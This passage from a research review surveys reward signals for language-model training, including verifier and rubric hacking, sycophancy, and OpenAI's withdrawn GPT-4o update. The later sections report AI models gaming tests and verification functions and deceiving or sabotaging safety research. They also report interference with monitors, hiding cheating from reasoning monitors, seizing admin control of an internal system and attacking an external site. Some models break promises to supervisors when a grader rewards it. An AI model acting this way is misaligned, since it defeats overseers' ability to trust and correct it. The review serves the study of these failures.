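| Cannot tell some similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Looks only at whether the stated decision is right | 0.714 |
| Ignores whether the explanation cites irrelevant features | 0.692 |
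| Asks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

In one run, the last check gave the policy 0.940 while the policy's true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A long enough list of features determines any decision, so the policy learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features when three were enough. It also padded them under the check that ignored irrelevant features.

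The check that scored only the decision failed for another reason. The model almost always stated the right decision, so every answer in a group usually scored 1, and the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

Checks that ranked explanations nearly correctly did little or no harm, even if their scores were too high or too low. One such check was the language-model judge, which picked the better of two explanations about 91% of the time in a separate test. That is encouraging for model judges, but the evidence that the judge did little or no harm comes from a single run on a task where it only had to identify which features an explanation mentioned.

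For the same amount of misranking, over-generous checks did 2.3 times as much harm as over-strict ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software, the ratio was 3.2, but the 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5. The check that tested only whether the cited features settled the decision did 0.218 points of harm in the original experiment, but only between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten new runs. None of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for this difference. The finding that over-generous checks do more harm is therefore much firmer than any estimate of how much harm they do.

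Over-generous checks did harm here but not in Zhang's experiment, most likely because padding works on every question, whereas a wrong program that passes three tests on one exercise is useless on the next. This fits Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that the harm depends less on how often a verifier is wrong than on whether the policy can find an error and exploit it repeatedly.

### Rubrics as a middle form

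Most requests have no single right answer to check against. A rubric breaks the judgement into written criteria, each with a weight, and a model judge decides which ones an answer meets. Experts wrote some rubrics, and language models generated others. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets, though some judges also give half marks, as in *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training models to answer research questions with search tools.

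Suppose the rubric for a question about a child's fever has three criteria: the answer says when to seek urgent care (weight 5), warns against aspirin (3) and recommends fluids (2). An answer that meets only the first two scores 0.8. Anyone can read these criteria and object to them, as with a fixed rule. But a model has to judge whether the answer meets them, so a rubric reward can fail because a criterion is bad or because the model misjudges the answer.

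In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these failures. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a weak judge in some runs and a strong one in others. A panel of three leading models, not used in training, graded the answers with the same rubrics. On medical questions, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

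Every 25 steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required point, or mentioned a related topic instead.

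The researchers also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with criteria written by doctors. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score, 0.293, at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge scored 0.316 at the end of training and was still improving.

Training the medical model with the strong judge still produced answers that did better on the rubric than in overall comparisons. A panel using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel compared whole answers without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

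The rubrics probably encouraged this. In a sample of 500, criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to check whether a statement was true or that something was absent. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. HealthBench also puts most of its weight (76.1%) on including things, so the rise to 0.316 is weaker evidence of better answers than it first appears.

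Strong judges disagree about whether more complete answers are worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), rubric training made answers to science questions more complete but more repetitive. One leading model preferred the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 pairs, while another judged that the extra completeness wasn't worth the length. The panel in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues also consisted of models, and the researchers trained each version only once. Without human readers, it's hard to say how much of the added length is padding.

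Mahmoud and colleagues found a possible warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the same policy was to write those answers without seeing it. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write as if it had the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end. This gives developers a rough idea of when to stop training, but it isn't a guarantee and can't detect faults in the rubric.

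### A rule first, then a model

A hybrid verifier applies the rules first and uses a model to check only the answers that the rules reject. If the rules accept 86% of right answers and the model accepts half of the rest, the hybrid accepts 93%. This also saves computing because the model checks fewer answers.

This hybrid arrangement is better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones. A nonsense answer fails the rule-based check and goes to the model, so the hybrid is about as easy to fool as the model alone. The fine-tuned verifier that failed after 450 steps was part of a hybrid.

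Researchers have reported modest gains, measured in points over rules alone, from adding a model verifier to rules or replacing the rules with one. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV and xVerify, two systems for checking mathematical answers.

| Verifier | Gain | Extra time | Known or possible weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyV, a small model that checks only what the rules reject | 2.6 to 2.8 | 6% per step | No published rate of wrong acceptances |
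| Rules, then the original small model (Huang and colleagues) | 2.3 | 25.7% overall | Easy to fool with deliberately bad answers |
| Rules, then the fine-tuned small model (Huang and colleagues) | 0.6 | Not given | Exploited after about 450 steps |
| xVerify, a model that gives a direct verdict | 0.8 | Not given | Small gain for a verifier far more accurate than rules |

The figures come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the designs. Small gains also call for some caution because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used models from one family, Qwen. Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model may have been trained on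 the benchmark's problems.

Developers can also train a verifier to resist known tricks, but as with reward models, each repair covers only the faults already found. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a judge on short texts that had fooled it, which prevented every collapse caused by wrong acceptances in their training runs. A new search then found other texts that the improved judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

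### Which tasks suit which signal

The evidence for rule-based checks is strongest for mathematics problems with short answers, where the rules almost never accept a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues recommend adding a model when the rules reject too many right answers, preferably one that gives its verdict directly. The case for this hybrid is stronger for general science questions, where the rules accepted only 47% of right answers and the hybrid raised the trained model's accuracy by 3.6 points.

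Tests are a sound reward for programming if developers first check them for wrong solutions that pass. Formal proofs come closest to a perfect check, but the checker only establishes that a proof fits the formal statement, which may not express the problem its author intended. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 faults across five collections of formal problems, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

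Rubrics are a reasonable choice for medical, scientific and other long answers that experts can break into parts. The evidence supports using a strong judge, writing criteria that penalise errors and padding, and checking whole answers without the rubric. Writing the criteria with a good answer at hand also helps. In a study by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for one trained on rubrics written without them.

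Reward signals are least reliable for creative writing and general helpfulness. For R1, DeepSeek used human-checked examples and trained on learned rewards for only a few hundred steps. By 2026 it had moved towards rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, for tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek-V4 combines rubric-guided training data with a reward model that writes out its judgements. The developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 also use rubric-style criteria, but they have published only part of their methods.

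## Studies of the human judgements that a learned reward copies

For creative writing and general helpfulness, where no program can check the answer, the standard is usually people's own judgement. A reward model trained on their choices can fail by mispredicting them. It can also predict them correctly when the choices do not express what people want:

reward − what people want = (reward − people's judgement) + (people's judgement − what people want)

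The first bracket on the right is the fitting error. More comparisons and larger reward models reduce it, and an experiment with a gold reward can measure only this error. The second bracket would remain even if the reward model predicted every choice perfectly.

Careless slips are a minor problem because they average out over many comparisons. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that a person chooses at random 10% of the time. That assumption doesn't help when something misleads every judge in the same way, as the camera angle did with the grasping robot. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

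### Labellers who rewarded copying

The same kind of error appeared when OpenAI first trained summarisers on human choices. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Paid labellers picked the best of four summaries, making 60,000 such choices for Reddit posts and another 60,000 for news articles. The researchers kept retraining the reward model on choices between the policy's latest summaries.

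The policy learned to copy, taking 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% of those in its summaries of news articles word for word from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of posts and 84% of articles. They slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source text to the policy's summaries.

Copying had an advantage in accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained by imitation. The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but not copying. The reference summaries for the news articles were also poor, as Stiennon and colleagues later found, so labellers had some reason to prefer the copied text.

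Even so, Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers were not judging the quality the researchers had in mind. They suspected that some labellers looked mainly for copied text, because that is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. The same labellers supplied the training data and did the final evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit their habits would still have had high win rates.

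ROUGE scores were higher for a policy that had first imitated human-written summaries and then trained on the labellers' choices, but labellers preferred the copying policy's summaries for 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles. The policy with the higher ROUGE scores copied much less, but only 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of its 30 news summaries were accurate. Neither ranking is clearly right, because a reader may want both accuracy and real condensation.

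### Agreeing with the user

A more serious concern is sycophancy, or seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowd workers' choices that Anthropic collected. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

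Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether judges would prefer a persuasive falsehood to the truth. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. For each prompt, they used a reward model to pick the most convincing of 4,096 answers that agreed with the user. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored this answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, which may partly reflect that a bare correction is less helpful. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored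 the false answer higher 45% of the time.

Five crowd workers judged each pair without being able to look anything up. They also usually preferred the explained correction and were less reliable on harder misconceptions. Since they were not the users being flattered, their errors suggest that they had trouble telling a well-argued falsehood from the truth.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can turn a mild bias into a strong one even when the reward model fits people's choices perfectly. Suppose people prefer an answer that endorses a false belief to one that corrects it 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the endorsement's reward is then higher by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of endorsing the belief by exp(0.20/β). If the model endorsed it half the time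 before training, it would do so 55% of the time with β = 1, and 88% of the time with β = 0.1. If people had preferred the correction 55% of the time, the same training would have made corrections equally common.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour answers that endorse a user's mistake. They added a mistaken view to each of a set of factual questions, generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with the models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsements had the higher average score. Best-of-n selection made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The experiment can't show how much of the preference for endorsements came from the labellers and how much from errors in fitting the reward models.

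Optimising the Claude 2 reward model also had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n selection with up to 32 samples made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat a user's mistake and to slant its feedback towards the user's opinion of a text. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences were not its only source.

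A newer study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), gives reason to doubt that people generally reward flattery. The researchers separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They used a language model to grade answers in three datasets of human choices, after finding that its verdicts matched people's about 92% of the time. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

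| Claims by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for more agreeable answers involved claims that deserved agreement. The worrying exception is Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. Its users often favoured the more agreeable answer when their moral or personal claims were invalid. Community Alignment's annotators, who came from five countries, leaned slightly the other way. These are raw differences, so they may partly reflect differences in the answers' length or quality.

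Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims, where agreement is justified, might learn that agreement is good in general and then reward it when the user is wrong. This would be an error in fitting the reward model, and adding more examples of users who need correcting could reduce it.

### Approval without correctness

Sharma and colleagues chose their persuasive answers deliberately. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training would produce such answers without deliberate selection. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers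 had three minutes for each answer about a story, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but evaluators approved of them more often. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
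|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

On the stories, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

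The programming reward was a fixed metric. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests. The rule's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators. A written rule can therefore reproduce the weaknesses of human judgement, just as a reward model does.

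The story results are much weaker evidence than they first appear. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model had access to the story. The policy saw only the beginning, which in about 86–88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer the question, according to GPT-4o. The policy could seldom work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could improve little except how persuasively the policy argued.

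Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy that reasoned before answering, and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They found that about 30% of the programming problems had also been cut short, but they did not retrain in the other two settings or repeat the human evaluation.

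The critique doesn't change the finding that the original evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. But the experiment mainly shows what happens when neither the policy nor its reward model has the facts, so it is poor evidence that RLHF usually has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. They distinguish paid annotators' choices from user feedback, which contributed to the sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o update in 2025.

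### Clicks and stated preferences

A developer can also use people's behaviour, such as clicks, replies and time spent, to learn what they want. Social media companies have long done this. In 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or stay on it for two minutes.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this signal with what users said they wanted. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order, answering questions about each tweet's content and whether they wanted to see more like it.

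The tweets that the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the user's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left users feeling worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer its political selections, even though earlier experiments at Twitter had found that this kind of ranking made people spend more time on the platform than a chronological one did.

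Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the tweets that each user rated highest. It contained less material that was angry, partisan or hostile, but it may have shown users more of what they already agreed with. The timeline used the ratings directly and so had no fitting error, which means that this possible drawback would come from the users' preferences.

This part of the study was exploratory and involved choosing among about 20 existing tweets, whereas a language model trained on similar ratings could write new text to earn high ratings. The experiment supports asking people rather than counting their clicks, but it doesn't show that their answers would stay reliable under heavy optimisation.

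### Averaging people who disagree

People often disagree about which output is better. Ziegler and colleagues had a shared understanding of the task, but when each picked one of four summaries or story continuations, they made the same choice only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with the paid labellers on 46% of Reddit summaries and 38% of continuations meant to sound positive. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a further source of bias, changes in a rater's own state.

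A 55% preference for one answer could mean that everyone is nearly indifferent, or that people are firmly split 55 to 45. The Bradley-Terry formula gives that answer a reward lead of 0.20 in both cases, because it treats disagreement as noise around a single shared scale. With β = 0.1, a policy that started out giving both answers equally often would give the majority's answer 88% of the time, including to the people who dislike it.

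Pooling raters' choices can also hide a good compromise. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, M, B from best to worst, and the other half rank them B, M, A. Each pair of answers splits the raters equally, so a perfectly fitted reward model gives all three the same score. The score doesn't reflect that nobody ranks M last, or how strongly raters dislike the answer they do rank last. Wang and colleagues describe this loss of information as compressing many different values into a single score.

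Telling the model who the user is could let it serve each group separately, but may also encourage flattery. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, without any further training.

### Ways to improve the judgements

Clearer instructions are the easiest remedy. In one simulated robot task, Christiano and colleagues asked raters to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright. Training on their choices worked better than training on choices generated from the task's written reward. Sharma and colleagues improved the Claude 2 reward model without new labels by inserting a request for truthful answers before the conversation it scored. Best-of-n selection then produced less sycophantic answers.

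Training the labellers also helps to bring their judgements closer to the developer's. In the later summarisation study, Stiennon and colleagues worked closely with their labellers, who agreed with the researchers as often as the researchers agreed with one another. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, the labellers had agreed with the researchers much less often than the researchers agreed with one another. But agreement with researchers is evidence of quality only if the researchers can recognise a good answer.

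Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the choices of several people. If five raters are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. If a persuasive answer reduces each rater's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Voting therefore corrects many individual mistakes but makes a common misconception more likely to decide the result.

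Shapira and colleagues propose that someone other than the prompt's writer judge the answers, since a writer who holds a false belief may reward answers that share it. This is a conjecture, and the crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' study made mistakes even though they had not written the prompts. The Meta datasets differ in too many other ways to test the idea.

The evidence is better for giving judges more time and information. The "true" answers in the story task were human judgements, made by three to five people without a time limit. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead of the imperfect rewards, correctness improved, and the remaining wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. Collecting untimed judgements from several people is expensive at scale. The study did not compare evaluators of different ability, so it can't show how much expertise alone would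 help.

Other models could help by criticising an answer, writing tests for a program or debating each other in front of a judge. Wen and colleagues cite a study by Khan and colleagues in which debate led to more truthful answers, but they note that most studies of such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

Replacing the human judge with a model does not necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when trained with rubrics that played these values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

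A developer can also correct the reward without changing the judgements. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on endorsing false beliefs that would stop training from making endorsement more common. In the 55% example it is 0.20, equal to the endorsement's lead. They did not test the penalty in training, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection. The penalty requires a detector for answers that endorse false beliefs, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors too.

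## What developers report from products and training runs

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, using a new reward based on how users rated its answers. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### A reward from users' thumbs

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. A newer signal used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. Nobody had rated the answers the model wrote during training, so the signal must have predicted users' ratings in some way, which makes it a learned reward.

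The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour more agreeable answers, as the studies of preference data also found. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

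An invented example shows how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the frank answer leads by 0.22. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, so training favours it even though neither signal has become less accurate.

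OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave its reward signals. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published three days earlier, had attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

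OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, so this one probably had the same bias as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of users' positive signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

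OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from user feedback and early usage that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the metrics look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to users' long-term satisfaction. A reward for long-term satisfaction would still depend on users' opinions, but it would be closer to the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton recommend, because users would have had time to see how the advice worked out.

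### Goblins

Another OpenAI reward had a fault that was harder to remove. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI trained with a reward for playful language. Users and employees noticed that OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an audit that compared answers to the same tasks with and without these words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the answers that contained them.

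The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that instruction.

OpenAI says the habit spread from the nerdy setting to others, and that fine-tuning models on text written by earlier models then reinforced it. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, so the company had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the goblins. The effects of a faulty reward, fixed or learned, can persist in later models after a developer removes it.

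### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Faults in programming checks can have more serious effects. The small model that Zhang trained on leaky test suites mostly made honest mistakes, but stronger models can cheat deliberately. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training, in which they planned to make a verification function accept everything.

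In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of how learning to cheat in this way affects the rest of a model's behaviour. The researchers used coding environments from the company's production training. According to Rogero's summary, learning to cheat drastically increased deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misconduct that develops from much narrower training.

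A plausible explanation is that each update strengthens whatever led the model to cheat. If what gets strengthened includes a general willingness to disregard what people want, it can also affect tasks that have no tests to cheat on. Anthropic had reported a simpler case in 2024, in which models that learned to game easy tasks went on to tamper with their own reward.

Further training with human feedback removed the misconduct from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, perhaps because most of the feedback was about other kinds of situations. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

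A more successful remedy was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model then learns to cheat when it has permission, which need not make it more likely to cheat without permission. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an earlier version, in which researchers trained a model on examples of cheating with prompts that asked for it, and the model did not learn to cheat.

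This fits the idea that the misconduct comes from treating cheating as a violation, but Rogero notes that researchers don't yet understand why inoculation works. Inoculation also leaves gaps, and Rogero cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on common remedies that can hide the misconduct until something in the context triggers it. Anthropic's researchers recommend inoculation as one safeguard among several.

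Developers can also repair the checks or penalise cheating directly. Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some of the GitHub commands that its coding models used to find existing solutions, but the models tried others. Monitoring a model's written reasoning helps detect cheating. But if developers include the monitor's output in the reward, the model can learn to keep cheating without revealing it in its reasoning.

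Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) followed up Anthropic's study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and found some of the same effect outside Anthropic's production training. They released their code and some of the trained models, so other researchers can examine the result in ways that a company's private training environments don't allow.

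Rogero reports that models in one OpenAI training run exploited an internal software system for over two months. They first used it to pass messages to each other and later gained administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July 2026, then patched the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate, and they then attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Because training had continued while the exploits were succeeding, it may have reinforced them.

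Anthropic has had cybersecurity incidents of its own. In September 2026 it wrote that its audits before release had not led it to expect such severe misalignment. It could not identify a single cause. It did find that biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models, and it suspected that better training environments were the reason. It also warned that reducing reward hacking gets harder. The work was continuing in October, when MediaPost covered it in *Anthropic Teaches 'Cheating' AI Models How To Behave* (2026).

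### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model can exploit a faulty check without any notion of being graded. For example, it might have learned to skip difficult tests because doing so used to earn reward. A model could instead work out what earns a high score from its grader, which may be a reward model or a program, and act accordingly. This second tendency, called reward-seeking, is hard to detect because, when the grader is good, a model trying to score well behaves just like one trying to do the task well.

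*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and the user prefers the opposite, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks.

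Let f be one of the two styles. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

If the first copy uses f in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. A model that followed the user instead would have a negative gap.

The researchers needed two copies because a model that has read many documents about a style may use it more just because the style is familiar, or because it infers that users like it too. Reversing the preferences between them largely cancels these effects. The researchers used documents instead of instructions in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the instructions or recognise a test.

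They applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve its capabilities. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three harmless style choices, the gap in the grader's favour tended to rise during training, whether the grader disagreed with the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other. Training therefore seems to have increased the grader's influence in particular, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

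The researchers then tested a choice with more at stake, in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. One set of documents describes a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reverses these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
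|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late checkpoint already broke promises at nearly the same rate before reading any of the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. Its behaviour changed because it came to believe that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, gave a similar result. A model whose honesty depends on such a belief might stop being honest if it thought that nobody was grading it.

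The accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describes checks on the method. The researchers trained one model to defer to the user, one to the grader and one to OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model favoured. They also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. One had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The other changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that reward hacking was less deeply ingrained in it.

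None of the o3 checkpoints had received safety training, so the figures do not describe the version that OpenAI released. They also come from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning, and doubt that safety training would reliably remove it. Penalising bad behaviour may only teach a reward-seeking model more about what its grader rewards.

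### Does reward become the goal?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning usually doesn't produce systems whose goal is reward, contrary to what many researchers had assumed. Reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust a model, and the model need not represent that number. If a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen whatever computations led to the rubbish going into the bin. The robot may later learn that the button controls its training. But if computations about the button have never led to reward, training will not have given the robot a tendency to seize it.

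One objection is that training selects for models that get a lot of reward. Turner replied that training selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal in a training maze is always the only red object, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for the number of surviving descendants without producing people who care mainly about how many descendants they have.

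The mathematical guarantees that an algorithm will find the reward-maximising policy hold only if it explores extremely thoroughly. In Turner's comparison, a person who explored that thoroughly would be certain to try every drug and become an addict. Real systems don't explore like that, so the guarantees don't apply to them.

Turner described how a model could come to seek reward. If it already makes some decisions because it expects them to be rewarded, and those decisions succeed, training will strengthen that way of deciding. Training on many different tasks might make this more likely, because thoughts about reward would be useful in all of them, unlike methods specific to one task. He said he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model.

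Højmark and colleagues studied a language model, which has read about graders and reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen its thoughts about them. In one example, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, but it is close to Turner's test for a reward optimiser, which is whether a system reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

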